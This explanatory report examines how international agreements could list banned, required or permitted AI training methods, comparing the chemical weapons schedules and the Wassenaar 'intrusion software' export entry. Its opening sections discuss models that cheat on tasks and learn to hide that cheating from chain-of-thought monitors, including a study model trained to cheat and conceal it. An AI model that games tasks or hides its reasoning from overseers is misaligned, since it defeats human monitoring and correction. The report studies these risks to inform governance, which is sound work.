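# Writing and updating lists of prohibited and required AI training techniques in agreements

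## What lists of training techniques are and how to judge them

A technique list, written into an international agreement or drawn up under one, names methods of training artificial intelligence (AI) models and bans them, requires them, or makes them the only methods allowed. Some proposed AI agreements include one. The idea comes from older treaties and export rules that list chemicals, drugs and dual-use goods (goods with both civil and military uses). It is an open question whether anyone can write a list of training methods precisely enough that an inspector can apply it and a developer cannot evade it.

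One rule that safety researchers have discussed since 2025 is not to reward or penalise a model's chain of thought in training, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Overseers read this text because models that misbehave often write down what they are about to do. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Let's hack", written by a model about to cheat. A model that loses reward for writing such things may stop writing them but keep cheating. Its monitorability, or how well an overseer can tell what it is doing from its reasoning and actions, would then have dropped with no improvement in its behaviour.

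Suppose an inspector applies that rule to a developer that gives its model a small penalty for long reasoning, to save computing costs. Read literally, the rule is breached, although the penalty ignores the content of the reasoning. The penalty also does some damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained a model for 200 steps with a length penalty. Its average monitorability on a set of hard science questions, judged by another language model on a scale from 0 to 4, fell about 8 percent, from 3.794 to 3.480. The inspector would therefore also need to decide how much loss matters.

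Other cases are harder to judge because the reward is not based directly on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues describe several. A developer may score only final answers, but the same internal numbers produce both the answer and the reasoning, so training one can also change the other. Human raters may see the reasoning while they grade the answer. Engineers may read the reasoning, notice that the model is exploiting a faulty exercise, and repair the exercise; over many training runs, this favours models whose reasoning did not reveal what they were doing. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the AI company Anthropic accidentally exposed the chain of thought to the scoring program in about 8 percent of training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview. An inspector would have to decide whether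 exposure alone breaks the rule, or only a score that changed because of it.

### How a model is made

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. The architecture is the plan of units and connections. Most leading models use the same architecture, the transformer, which has an "attention" mechanism for picking out the relevant parts of the input. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes.

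The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 experts, divides AI training into stages. Developers first collect and filter training data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then refines it, mainly in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply examples of good responses and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a person or program scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use post-training to teach models to write long chains of thought, which has brought large gains in mathematics and programming. Another method, distillation, trains a "student" model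 on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model.

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

A "technique" can belong to any of these stages. It may be an architecture, a way of filtering data, or a formula for turning scores into weight changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build most advanced models, partly because companies protect trade secrets.

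### Kinds of list and kinds of entry

A banned list prohibits specific methods, such as training that rewards or penalises the chain of thought, and any new method is legal until the parties add it to the list. A permitted list, such as "use these four training algorithms and no others", makes any new method illegal until somebody approves it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has a list of this kind for its larger training runs. A required list obliges developers to do something, such as train every model to refuse requests for help with nerve agents, and doesn't restrict the rest of their work. If the body in charge of a list is slow to update it, a banned list lets developers use dangerous new methods in the meantime, whereas a permitted list keeps them from using harmless ones.

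Each item on a list also needs a definition, and drafters have five main ways to write one.

| Definition | What it covers | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Named entry | One identified item | Group Relative Policy Optimization, a particular reinforcement learning algorithm |
| Family entry | Every item with a stated structure, within stated limits | Any training in which a score computed from the chain of thought changes the weights |
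| Parameter entry | Every item above a measured value | Any training run over 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Purpose test | Anything done for a stated end, listed or not | Any training meant to make a model's reasoning harder to monitor |
| Outcome rule | What the finished model can or cannot do, whatever method produced it | No model may score above a set mark on tests of AI research skill |

The chain-of-thought rule is a family entry, and the inspector's trouble with it comes from the edges of the family.

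An outcome rule targets the finished model, which is what does the harm. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting system, but they use FLOP because nobody can confidently predict, before training, what a new model will be able to do. Testing after training only partly solves this problem. A test can show that a model has an ability, but Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that it is not currently feasible to put an upper bound on a model's capabilities. He suggests combining a parameter entry, which limits computer code to at most 5 percent of the training data, with a ceiling on test scores for AI research.

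Purpose tests have a different weakness. They cover methods that no drafter thought of, but someone has to prove intent. The 2025 draft agreement bans developing superintelligence "by any means" and presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits has that aim. An inspector then has to show only that the limits were broken, so enforcement again depends on the parameter entries.

### Why the lists sit in annexes

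Treaties usually put long lists in annexes rather than in their main articles. An annex normally binds the parties as firmly as the rest of the treaty, according to a drafting guide from ITCILO, the training centre of the International Labour Organization. Drafters use annexes for technical detail that would clutter the main text. The *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (UNFCCC) restricts its annexes to lists, forms and similar descriptive material.

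The practical advantage of an annex is that the parties can change it without renegotiating the treaty. *Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose schedules list toxic chemicals and their ingredients, sets out separate procedures for amending the main text and changing the list. To amend the main text, a third of the member states must support holding a conference, a majority of all members must vote in favour with none against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment. A change to the list needs no conference or ratification. The treaty body's Director-General has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and its Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends adoption and no state objects within a further 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after the members receive notice. These periods total 420 days.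 If any state objects, the members decide at their next full meeting. The nuclear test ban treaty has a comparable "simplified" process for parts of its protocol and annexes, according to an analysis on the Federation of American Scientists website.

A list can still be slow to change after it moves to an annex. Bélanger and Morin (2023), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, collected 491 amendment procedures from 691 environmental agreements and found that most of the procedures protect each state's power to block a change. Looser procedures often let reluctant states opt out, which leaves members with different lists. The Stockholm Convention on long-lived pollutants began with 12 substances and later gained 20 more. Of those 20, Australia had accepted none, India eight and China eleven. The harm from such a split is partly local for chemicals, but it could be worse for training techniques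 because a developer might rent computers in a state that had opted out.

### Four tests

An entry can fail in four ways, whether it covers chemicals or code, and each gives a test.

1. Does the entry cover what is dangerous and little else?
2. Can an inspector decide each case from evidence available in time?
3. How cheap is a substitute, that is, an item that does the same job and falls outside the entry?
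4. Can the parties change the list as fast as the technology changes?

The chain-of-thought rule does badly on coverage in both directions. It is over-inclusive, meaning that it catches harmless or even useful things. For example, a literal ban would prohibit a training method that Anwar and colleagues built, which rewards the chain of thought to make it more informative. For each prompt, the model writes several pairs of reasoning and answer. A piece of reasoning earns a high reward when it makes its own answer much more probable than the other pieces of reasoning do on average. They tried this on a small model that they had trained to cheat on programming tests and hide it. The share of cheating caught by a monitor reading the chain of thought rose from 1.4 to 37.4 percent, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. However, the model had been made to cheat for the experiment,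 and the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

The same rule is under-inclusive because it misses other causes of the same harm. OpenAI found that scoring programs had seen the chain of thought in part of its training. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside assessment by Redwood Research, identifies two other causes that could plausibly matter more. One is supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of earlier models, which may pass on their habits of concealment. The other is ordinary reward for good-looking answers, which can also affect the reasoning.

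Whether an inspector can decide a case depends heavily on what the inspector is allowed to see. Redwood Research estimates that checking 100 random inputs to the scoring program would probably have exposed Anthropic's 8 percent fault. The chance that 100 random draws all miss a fault of that size is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. An earlier fault at Anthropic affected fewer than 0.01 percent of episodes, so the same check would have had at most a 1 percent chance of finding an example. A stronger check is to alter only the reasoning in a sample of transcripts and see whether the score changes. Both checks require access to the developer's scoring program and records.

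Timing is also a problem, because there may be no representative sample of exercises to draw from before the first full training run. OpenAI found its own cases by scanning runs that had already finished, when the question was whether any damage had been done. The affected scoring program had handled 1.5 percent of training episodes for the model GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research thought serious damage was unlikely but could not rule it out, partly because OpenAI keeps the scale of its reinforcement learning confidential. An inspector without a right to that number would have the same difficulty.

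Fast amendment matters most for entries that contain numbers. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a FLOP limit that took the chemical treaty's full 420 days to change would be about three and a half times too loose on the day it took effect. Their draft therefore lets the head of its technical body tighten such limits immediately, for 30 days, until the member governments on its council decide.

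### Molecules and descriptions

Training techniques differ most from chemicals when it comes to substitutes. A laboratory can measure a molecule's structure in a sample without relying on the owner's account. To get around a chemical entry, someone has to find a different molecule that does the same job and then make it. A training technique is a description of a procedure, and no established test can recover that procedure from the finished weights. Researchers have proposed ways to verify which data went into a model, but Scher judges that these need more work before inspectors could use them.

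The same training update can also be described as a different technique. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), shows how close the two main post-training methods are. Supervised fine-tuning takes a response y* that the developer supplies for a prompt x and moves the weights in the direction ∇log π(y*|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. This makes y* more likely. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the model itself and moves the weights along r(x,y) ∇log π(y|x), averaged over those samples, where r is the reward. If the reward is 1/π(y|x) when the model produces exactly y* and zero otherwise, the average is ∇log π(y*|x), because the model produces y* with probability π(y*|x) and the two factors cancel. This is the same as the supervised update, so supervised fine-tuning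 can be written as reinforcement learning with an unusual reward.

In practice, reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning still behave differently. Reinforcement learning trains on fresh output from the model, and models that have had only supervised fine-tuning may struggle with unfamiliar kinds of problem. But fine-tuning can be a good enough substitute to get around a rule. If the rule bans rewarding the chain of thought, for example, a developer could have the model write a thousand chains of thought and fine-tune it on the ones a reviewer likes. The code would contain no reward, but the pressure on the reasoning would be much the same. Jiang and colleagues describe work that treats fine-tuning on selected examples as an indirect way of maximising a reward.

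A drafter can close that gap by widening the family to any process in which the content of the reasoning influences the weights. The wider entry would cover the fine-tuning trick, but also the repair method of Anwar and colleagues and arguably all supervised training on worked solutions, which is a common way to teach a model to reason.

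## The chemical weapons schedules, 1980 to 1997

A broad rule against chemical weapons is hard to apply and a precise one is easy to get around, so the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention included both. The broad rule bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. The precise rule consists of three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors may visit. Work on the treaty began in Geneva in 1980, states started signing it in 1993, and it entered into force in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, runs the inspections.

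### A ban that turns on purpose

Article II of the Convention defines a chemical weapon, starting with all toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them), "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". This rule is known as the general purpose criterion. Under it, the same drum of liquid can be a legal industrial chemical or an illegal weapon, depending on what its owner intends to do with it. A toxic chemical is any chemical, whatever its origin, whose action on life processes can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals.

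Article II of the Convention lists permitted purposes rather than permitted chemicals. The purposes are peaceful uses such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control. Any other purpose is forbidden. The Convention does not define a weapons purpose, as OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* points out. A list of purposes probably needs little updating, because new kinds of purpose arise far less often than new chemicals.

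A chemical can be a chemical weapon even if it is not on the schedules. The Convention's definition of riot control agents, such as tear gas, covers only chemicals "not listed in a Schedule". Police may use tear gas on a riot, but an army that uses it as a method of warfare breaks the Convention. The Convention does not define herbicides, but a herbicide used deliberately to harm people could also count as a chemical weapon.

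The rest of the riot control definition concerns the chemical's effects, which must be irritation or disablement that starts quickly and soon wears off. Applying this takes expert judgement. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered 60 chemicals and advised that 17 fitted the definition, according to *The "Science for Diplomats" Annex on Chemicals* (2019).

Intent is harder to establish than effects, so Article II also requires the types and quantities of chemicals to be consistent with their claimed purpose. A laboratory that claims to be testing gas masks could not justify holding tonnes of nerve agent. The definition of a weapons production facility applies a similar test to unlisted chemicals. It includes equipment for making any chemical that could be used as a weapon and has no permitted use above 1 tonne a year in the country concerned. Someone must still determine how much of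 a chemical a country legitimately needs, and if the chemical is widely traded, an owner can usually give a plausible explanation for the amount.

### What the schedules are for

According to OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They identify chemicals for verification through declarations and inspections. The negotiators had decided to separate the definition from the schedules before they finished the treaty. A draft from the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum where they met, defined precursors in general terms and noted that the schedules held those "identified for monitoring".

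This arrangement makes a gap in the schedules less serious. An unlisted dangerous chemical may not be subject to the stricter declarations and inspections, but making it for use as a weapon is still illegal. The 2025 draft AI agreement has a similar backstop in its ban on developing superintelligence "by any means".

The *Annex* contains guidelines for deciding where a chemical belongs:

- **Schedule 1** is for chemicals with little or no permitted use. Either a state has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon, or it poses a high risk for another reason. It may closely resemble a Schedule 1 chemical in structure and have, or be likely to have, comparable properties. It may be toxic enough, and suitable enough in other ways, to be used as a weapon. Or it may be the precursor for the last single step in making a Schedule 1 chemical. Sarin and ricin are in this schedule.
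- **Schedule 2** is for chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Part A lists toxic chemicals that could serve as weapons. Part B lists precursors that matter in making chemicals from Schedule 1 or from part A, including those used in the final stage.
- **Schedule 3** is for chemicals that industry may make in large commercial quantities. They have a past as weapons, are toxic enough that they might become weapons, or are important for making chemicals in Schedule 1 or part B of Schedule 2. Phosgene and hydrogen cyanide are examples.

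The schedules therefore sort chemicals by commercial use as well as danger. A history of use as a weapon counts towards listing in both Schedule 1 and Schedule 3, but Schedule 3 is for chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. Strict controls on a chemical that factories make by the thousand tonnes would burden many lawful businesses.

Phrases such as "high risk" and "significant risk" are vague, and states only have to take the guidelines into account. The vagueness does limited harm because governments interpret the guidelines when they decide whether to list something, while plant managers and inspectors work from the finished entry and never have to decide what a significant risk is. Drafters of an AI list could do the same by using loose criteria for adding a technique and tightly defining each technique they add.

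Once a chemical is on a schedule, the duties depend on quantity. Facilities generally must declare Schedule 1 chemicals if they make more than 100 grams a year. The thresholds for the other schedules are much higher.

| Category | Declaration required above, per year | Inspection possible above, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2A, chemicals marked with an asterisk | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Other Schedule 2A chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
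| Schedule 2B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention lists these inspection limits in *Thresholds*, and both Schedule 3 figures are in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty. The negotiators also let inspectors visit, at least occasionally, plants that make more than 200 tonnes a year of certain unscheduled organic chemicals, because a versatile plant could switch to making something else.

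### One entry, thousands of molecules

The first entry in Schedule 1 covers a family of chemicals. The *Annex on Chemicals* defines the family as "O-Alkyl (<=C10, incl. cycloalkyl) alkyl (Me, Et, n-Pr or i-Pr)-phosphonofluoridates" and lists the nerve agents sarin and soman as examples. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a version for American companies that adds the word "Family" and a note that the entry is "not limited to" those examples.

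The wording describes a molecule with a fixed core and two variable groups. The core is a phosphorus atom attached to a fluorine atom and an oxygen atom. The first variable group is attached directly to the phosphorus and must be methyl (one carbon atom), ethyl (two), normal propyl (three in a row) or isopropyl (three, attached by the middle one). The second is attached to the phosphorus through another oxygen atom. It can be any alkyl group, meaning one made only of carbon and hydrogen with single bonds between the carbons, with up to ten carbons in a chain, a branching tree or a ring. In sarin, the first group is methyl and the second is isopropyl.

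Someone who knows a molecule's structure can therefore decide whether it belongs by checking that it has the core, that the group on the phosphorus is one of the four, and that the other group is an alkyl group with ten carbons or fewer. The decision does not depend on who made the chemical, why they made it or how toxic it is. A molecule with eleven carbons in the second position is outside the entry. A broader entry in part B of Schedule 2 still covers it, but declarations there start only at 1 tonne a year.

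The size of the family is a matter of counting trees. Take the carbon atom that attaches to the oxygen. It has three other bonds, and each leads either to a hydrogen atom or to a smaller alkyl group. The order of the three doesn't matter, so arrangements that differ only in order count once. OEIS's *A000598*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, gives the resulting formula:

A(x) = 1 + (x/6) × [A(x)³ + 3A(x)A(x²) + 2A(x³)]

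Here the coefficient of xⁿ in A(x) is the number of alkyl groups with n carbons, and the 1 stands for a hydrogen atom. The bracket, divided by six, averages over the six ways to rearrange three positions. One leaves them all in place, three swap a pair, and two rotate all three. With the smaller cases already counted, A(x) = 1 + x + x² + 2x³ + ..., and the coefficient of x³ is 13 in A(x)³, 3 in A(x)A(x²) and 1 in A(x³). The number of groups with four carbons is therefore (13 + 3×3 + 2×1)/6 = 4.

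For one to ten carbons, the numbers are 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, 17, 39, 89, 211 and 507, which add up to 879. With four choices for the group on the phosphorus, the entry covers 4 × 879 = 3,516 structures. This count excludes ring-shaped groups, which the entry also includes, and stereoisomers, which have the same connections between atoms but a different arrangement in space. More than half of the 3,516 structures have a ten-carbon group. A limit of eleven carbons would have added 4 × 1,238 = 4,952 structures, more than doubling the count.

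By comparison, states declared 2,236 scheduled chemicals across all three schedules from 1997 to the end of 2023, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most members of the sarin family have therefore never been declared, and the entry also covers members that no chemist has yet made. This broad coverage is the main advantage of a family entry over a list of names. A substitute that the entry doesn't cover has to come from outside the family, because swapping one chemical group for another within the definition only produces another member.

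Even specialists can miscount the compounds in a set. *Nomenclature, Chemical Abstracts Service Numbers, Isomer Enumeration, Ring Strain and Stereochemistry* (2020), a paper by OPCW staff and other scientists on how chemistry affects treaty duties, gave wrong numbers for several sets. In a *Comment* on the paper, Rücker, Meringer and Wassermann (2021) calculated the correct numbers with a program that generates every possible structure, and the original team's *Reply* (2021) proposed corrections. The mistakes had no effect on the law, because an inspector has to classify the molecule at hand and never needs a complete list of the others.

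### Exceptions and loose edges

Listing a broad family of chemicals causes few problems in Schedule 1, where the chemicals have little lawful use. In Schedule 2 it is more likely to catch ordinary products. One entry there covers every chemical outside Schedule 1 that has a phosphorus atom attached to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group and to no other carbon atom. The rest of the molecule can be almost anything and any size. The negotiators exempted one unwanted case, the insecticide fonofos, by name, and did the same for two members of a family of amino alcohols elsewhere in the schedule. Named exemptions can correct an over-inclusive entry, but only for products that somebody has thought to mention.

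Even entries this exact left some questions open. They do not specify whether they cover "labelled" versions of a listed chemical, which chemists make with unusually heavy atoms of the same elements. The Scientific Advisory Board recommended counting these versions and all stereoisomers. The board also found no scientific reason to treat a chemical and its salt differently, although the treaty mentions salts in only some entries. Its recommendations are advice, printed in the OPCW guide as annotations to the treaty text, so a company that reads an entry literally could reach a different answer.

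### Names, registry numbers and software

Few people who handle chemicals in trade see a drawing of the molecule. A customs officer sees a name on a form, perhaps with a CAS number, which the Chemical Abstracts Service assigns to each substance in the scientific literature. Neither the name nor the number is a reliable way to identify a chemical. Pontes (2019), in *What Is The Language of Chemistry?*, lists dozens of names for sarin in several languages and warns that the list is incomplete. The treaty gives one CAS number for sarin, but its stereoisomers, labelled forms and hydrates have others. Sarin's molecular formula, C₄H₁₀FO₂P, isn't a reliable identifier either, because five other chemicals in her comparison have the same atoms in a different arrangement.

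To get around this, *Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare* (Costanzi, 2021) proposed software that would convert any chemical name or registry number into a structure and compare it with a database of controlled chemicals. Companies already had similar software for narcotics. Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* describes a prototype containing the individual chemicals and chemical families from eight control lists. Canada's defence research agency tested it in 2022, according to Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing*. American University has since released a free web version by Costanzi that checks a substance against the Convention's schedules and two sets of export controls.

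These tools check only the name on the form. Checking the contents of the drum still requires a laboratory. But the tools let people who are not chemists apply a rule written by chemists, which is possible because chemistry has standard notations. One of these, the International Chemical Identifier, represents each structure as a string of characters, which Pontes likens to a barcode. No such notation exists for training methods. It would have to give the same string to two descriptions of the same procedure, even if a developer had rewritten a supervised update as reinforcement learning. Until someone develops one, an inspector reading a developer's description of its training may be unable to tell whether it used a listed method, just as a customs officer may be unable to identify a chemical from its trade name alone.

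### Twelve years to define "low concentration"

The schedules did not change until 2020, according to the record of changes in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The longer-running dispute was over what counts as a "low concentration" of a scheduled chemical in a mixture, a number the negotiators had left blank. Scheduled chemicals often occur in mixtures, and it would be pointless to make companies declare every trace. Under the treaty, a mixture with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical needs no declaration unless the chemical is so easy to recover, and present in such weight, that it poses a risk to the Convention. The member states were to write guidelines for applying this rule at a later date.

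The commission that prepared for the treaty's entry into force did not settle the concentration limits and passed the question on in 1997. Governments meanwhile set their own. In OPCW's *Guidelines for Provisions Regarding Scheduled Chemicals in Low Concentrations* (1999), the member states acknowledged that these differing rules could lead to uneven declarations and inspections. They agreed that a declaration should depend on both the amount of the chemical and its concentration, with the concentration limit "yet to be determined". They indicated that setting this limit was difficult because it would have economic consequences for their industries and was tied to the question of how to apply the restrictions on trade with non-members to mixtures.

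The limits for Schedule 2B and Schedule 3 chemicals were easier to settle but took another year. OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low Concentration Limits for Declarations* (2000) exempted mixtures with 30 percent or less of such a chemical from declaration. For the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2A, the states asked the Scientific Advisory Board to study the matter, and it reported in February 2001. In 2008 a review conference noted "with concern" that the states had still not decided. They did so in December 2009, more than twelve years after the treaty entered into force.

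OPCW's *Guidelines Regarding Low-Concentration Limits for Declarations of Schedule 2A and 2A\* Chemicals* (2009) set cut-offs at 1 and 10 percent. A mixture with 1 percent or less of a Schedule 2A chemical needs no declaration, whatever the amount. Between 1 and 10 percent, a company is exempt only if its annual amount is below the inspection threshold, which is 1 tonne for most of these chemicals. Above 10 percent, the ordinary declaration threshold applies. For example, a plant that processes 2 tonnes a year of a chemical with a 1-tonne inspection threshold must declare it if it is in 40 tonnes of a 5 percent mixture, but not if it is in 200 tonnes of a 1 percent mixture.

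That result is defensible for chemicals, because the weaker mixture takes more work to separate. The reasoning does not carry over easily to training data. Scher's proposed limit on computer code, 5 percent of a model's training data, is also a concentration limit. A developer could meet it by keeping all the code and adding other text, and the model could still learn from the code without separating it out. Limiting the total amount of code as well as the percentage would prevent this.

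The delay arose because the states had not agreed on a number, not because of the Convention's amendment procedure. They did not have to amend or ratify anything, yet they took about ten times as long as the 420 days allowed for an undisputed change to an annex. Importing and exporting countries also reported quantities that did not match, partly because they had no shared understanding of "import" and "export". The member states did not adopt a definition of these terms for use in declarations until 2008, according to the World Trade Organization.

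The agreement in The Hague also did not change the rules companies follow, because each government has to put the limits into national law. An earlier US regulation counted a Schedule 2 chemical in a mixture only if its concentration was 30 percent or more. The United States tightened its limits for Schedule 2A in July 2023, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2023), more than thirteen years after the 2009 decision. Other countries were slower still. In July 2025 the OPCW sent out its *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (2025) to ask governments whether they had adopted the 2009 limits and, if not, whether they expected to do so in 2026.

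## Dual-use export lists and the "intrusion software" entry, 1996 to 2021

In December 2013, 41 governments added an entry on "intrusion software" to a shared export list and defined the software by what it does. Like software, a training method is a procedure rather than a substance, so this entry is probably the closest precedent for a list of AI training techniques. The United States took until March 2022 to bring a version of the rule into force, because its first attempt covered much ordinary computer security work.

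The list belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods. A company can still sell a listed item abroad, but it needs a licence from its own government, which may refuse.

### A list that needs everyone's consent

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. According to the Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), CoCom's 17 members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist in March 1994. They kept using its lists while they negotiated a successor. The Arrangement had 33 founding members, including Russia, and its own lists applied from 1 November 1996.

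Members propose changes each year and decide on them at a meeting in December. Every decision needs consensus, so a single objection blocks a change, unlike in the chemical treaty. This rule has left the group deadlocked since 2022.

The agreed text has no legal force until each member writes it into its own law, and the decision on each sale is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". For the more sensitive items, a member can approve a sale that another member has refused in the past three years, but it must tell the rest within 60 days. Some countries may therefore apply the same list more strictly than others.

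When choosing dual-use items to list, members consider whether countries outside the group also supply the item, whether members can control its export effectively, whether another regime already covers it, and whether they can write "a clear and objective specification" of it. A published training method would do badly on the supply and control criteria, since anyone can download the paper describing it.

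### Numbers, design and know-how

Entries for hardware often set a numerical limit. In 2013 the members raised the limit for computers from 3.0 to 8.0 Weighted TeraFLOPS, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013). The unit measures trillions of arithmetic operations a second, adjusted for the type of processor. An engineer can calculate from a machine's specifications whether it exceeds the limit, and the members can allow for faster computers by changing one figure. But a manufacturer can design a product to fall just below the limit.

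Many parts and programs have no such number, so drafters tie them to a listed item with the phrase "specially designed". The phrase covers a circuit board developed for a listed computer, but not an ordinary board that happens to fit. The Wassenaar list puts quotation marks around the terms it defines but not around this one, so members have to interpret it themselves. The definition in US regulations exempts common parts such as screws and washers. Because the phrase concerns an item's history, two identical boards could have different legal status, and an inspector would need the design records to tell them apart.

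Know-how is even harder to define. The Arrangement defines "technology" as the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, including blueprints, manuals and personal instruction. A control on everything useful for building a fast computer would cover engineering textbooks. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2015) therefore opens with a General Technology Note, which controls technology only if it is "required" for a listed item. "Required" means the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. If the performance limit is 8, the knowledge that takes a machine from 7 to 9 needs a licence, but instructions for fitting its power supply do not. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt.

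The "required" rule works well when the entry for an item includes a number, because the number determines which knowledge is relevant, but much less well when the entry describes a behaviour.

### Catch-all clauses

Drafters cannot list an item they have not thought of, so export rules include catch-all clauses, which cover unlisted items when the exporter knows or is told of a forbidden end use. The Wassenaar members agreed on a limited version in 2003. Under it, an exporter needs a licence to sell an unlisted dual-use item to a country under an arms embargo if the exporter's government warns that the item may be for military use there. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it, and the government then decides whether to require a licence.

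This makes substitutes less useful without anyone having to describe them. A dealer who sells an embargoed army an unlisted equivalent of a listed component still needs permission. However, the rule works only if someone knows or suspects what the buyer intends. The Arrangement's guidance gives warning signs, such as a customer who lacks the skills to use the product, declines routine installation and training, or orders far too many.

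A catch-all clause also depends on a sale, so it would not cover a developer that invents an unlisted training method and uses it in its own data centre. A catch-all clause for training would need another trigger, perhaps a duty to report any new method that the developer has reason to think would have a forbidden effect.

### A kind of software, defined by what it does

The Arab Spring uprisings exposed how authoritarian governments used Western surveillance software against dissidents. Campaigners pressed the British government to restrict the trade, and in 2013 Britain and France negotiated two new Wassenaar entries (Hinck, 2018, *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*). One covered systems that monitor internet traffic across a network. The other concerned "intrusion software" and targeted toolkits, such as Hacking Team's RCS, that companies sold to police and intelligence agencies.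 Just Security, a law and policy website, also cites FinFisher as an example. FinFisher's parent company told secret police agencies that the product used security lapses in software updates to install spyware covertly.

To count as "intrusion software", a program must meet two conditions. It must be "specially designed or modified to avoid detection" by monitoring tools or to get past a device's "protective countermeasures". It must also either extract or alter data, or make a "modification of the standard execution path of a program" so that the device runs instructions from outside.

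Monitoring tools include antivirus programs and firewalls. Protective countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off part of the machine. The "execution path" is the order in which a program carries out its instructions. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to send it input that diverts it from that path to the attacker's commands. The drafters explicitly exempted several kinds of product, including debuggers, copy protection and software for tracking a company's own equipment.

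Intrusion software itself needed no licence. The members controlled the things around it, apparently so that researchers could still exchange samples of malicious code.

| Entry | What it controlled in 2013 | Defensive work that it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| 4.A.5 | Equipment specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software | Systems for testing a client's network by breaking into it |
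| 4.D.4 | Software specially designed for the same tasks | Programs that generate exploits automatically to show which flaws are serious |
| 4.E.1.c | Technology for developing intrusion software | Unpublished research on flaws and how to exploit them |

The digital rights group Access Now described the controls as "controversial and poorly understood", partly because the definition of "intrusion software" was separate from the items that needed a licence.

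### What security researchers found

Computer scientists soon pointed out that the second half of the definition describes normal programming. *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security...* (Bratus, Capelis and colleagues, 2014) gave the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts and redirects a running program. Engineers use it to patch, monitor and debug software. BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself by altering the operating system's execution path. It protected users when Microsoft had no solution of its own.

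These examples are weaker than they look, because the definition also requires a program to evade monitoring or defeat protection, and a general-purpose library isn't obviously designed to do either. Bratus (2015) argued in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* that this condition excludes little of importance. Defenders have little interest in exploits that existing protections already stop, so they study the ones that get through. They also have to break protective measures themselves, for instance when ransomware uses them to prevent anyone from repairing an infected machine.

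His main objection was to the word "standard". Nobody can determine a program's standard execution path from its code, because "standard" means what its programmers intended. Observing what the program usually does doesn't solve this, since a rarely used feature may be legitimate. Some features have turned out to be security holes more than 20 years after programmers added them. The drafters had wanted a purely technical description that avoided questions of intent, but theirs depends on the intent of whoever wrote the program under attack. A rule against departures from "standard" post-training would have the same fault, because no specification of standard post-training exists.

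Bratus and his co-authors proposed controlling "exfiltration software" instead. They defined it as software that sends out data it did not create, without informed permission from the data's creator or the computer's user. Permission is easier to check than a standard execution path, because an inspector can see whether the program requests it. But the definition's exception for "routine and expected behavior" is open to much the same objection. The definition would also miss a program that plants false evidence on a computer and sends nothing back.

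### The American proposal of 2015

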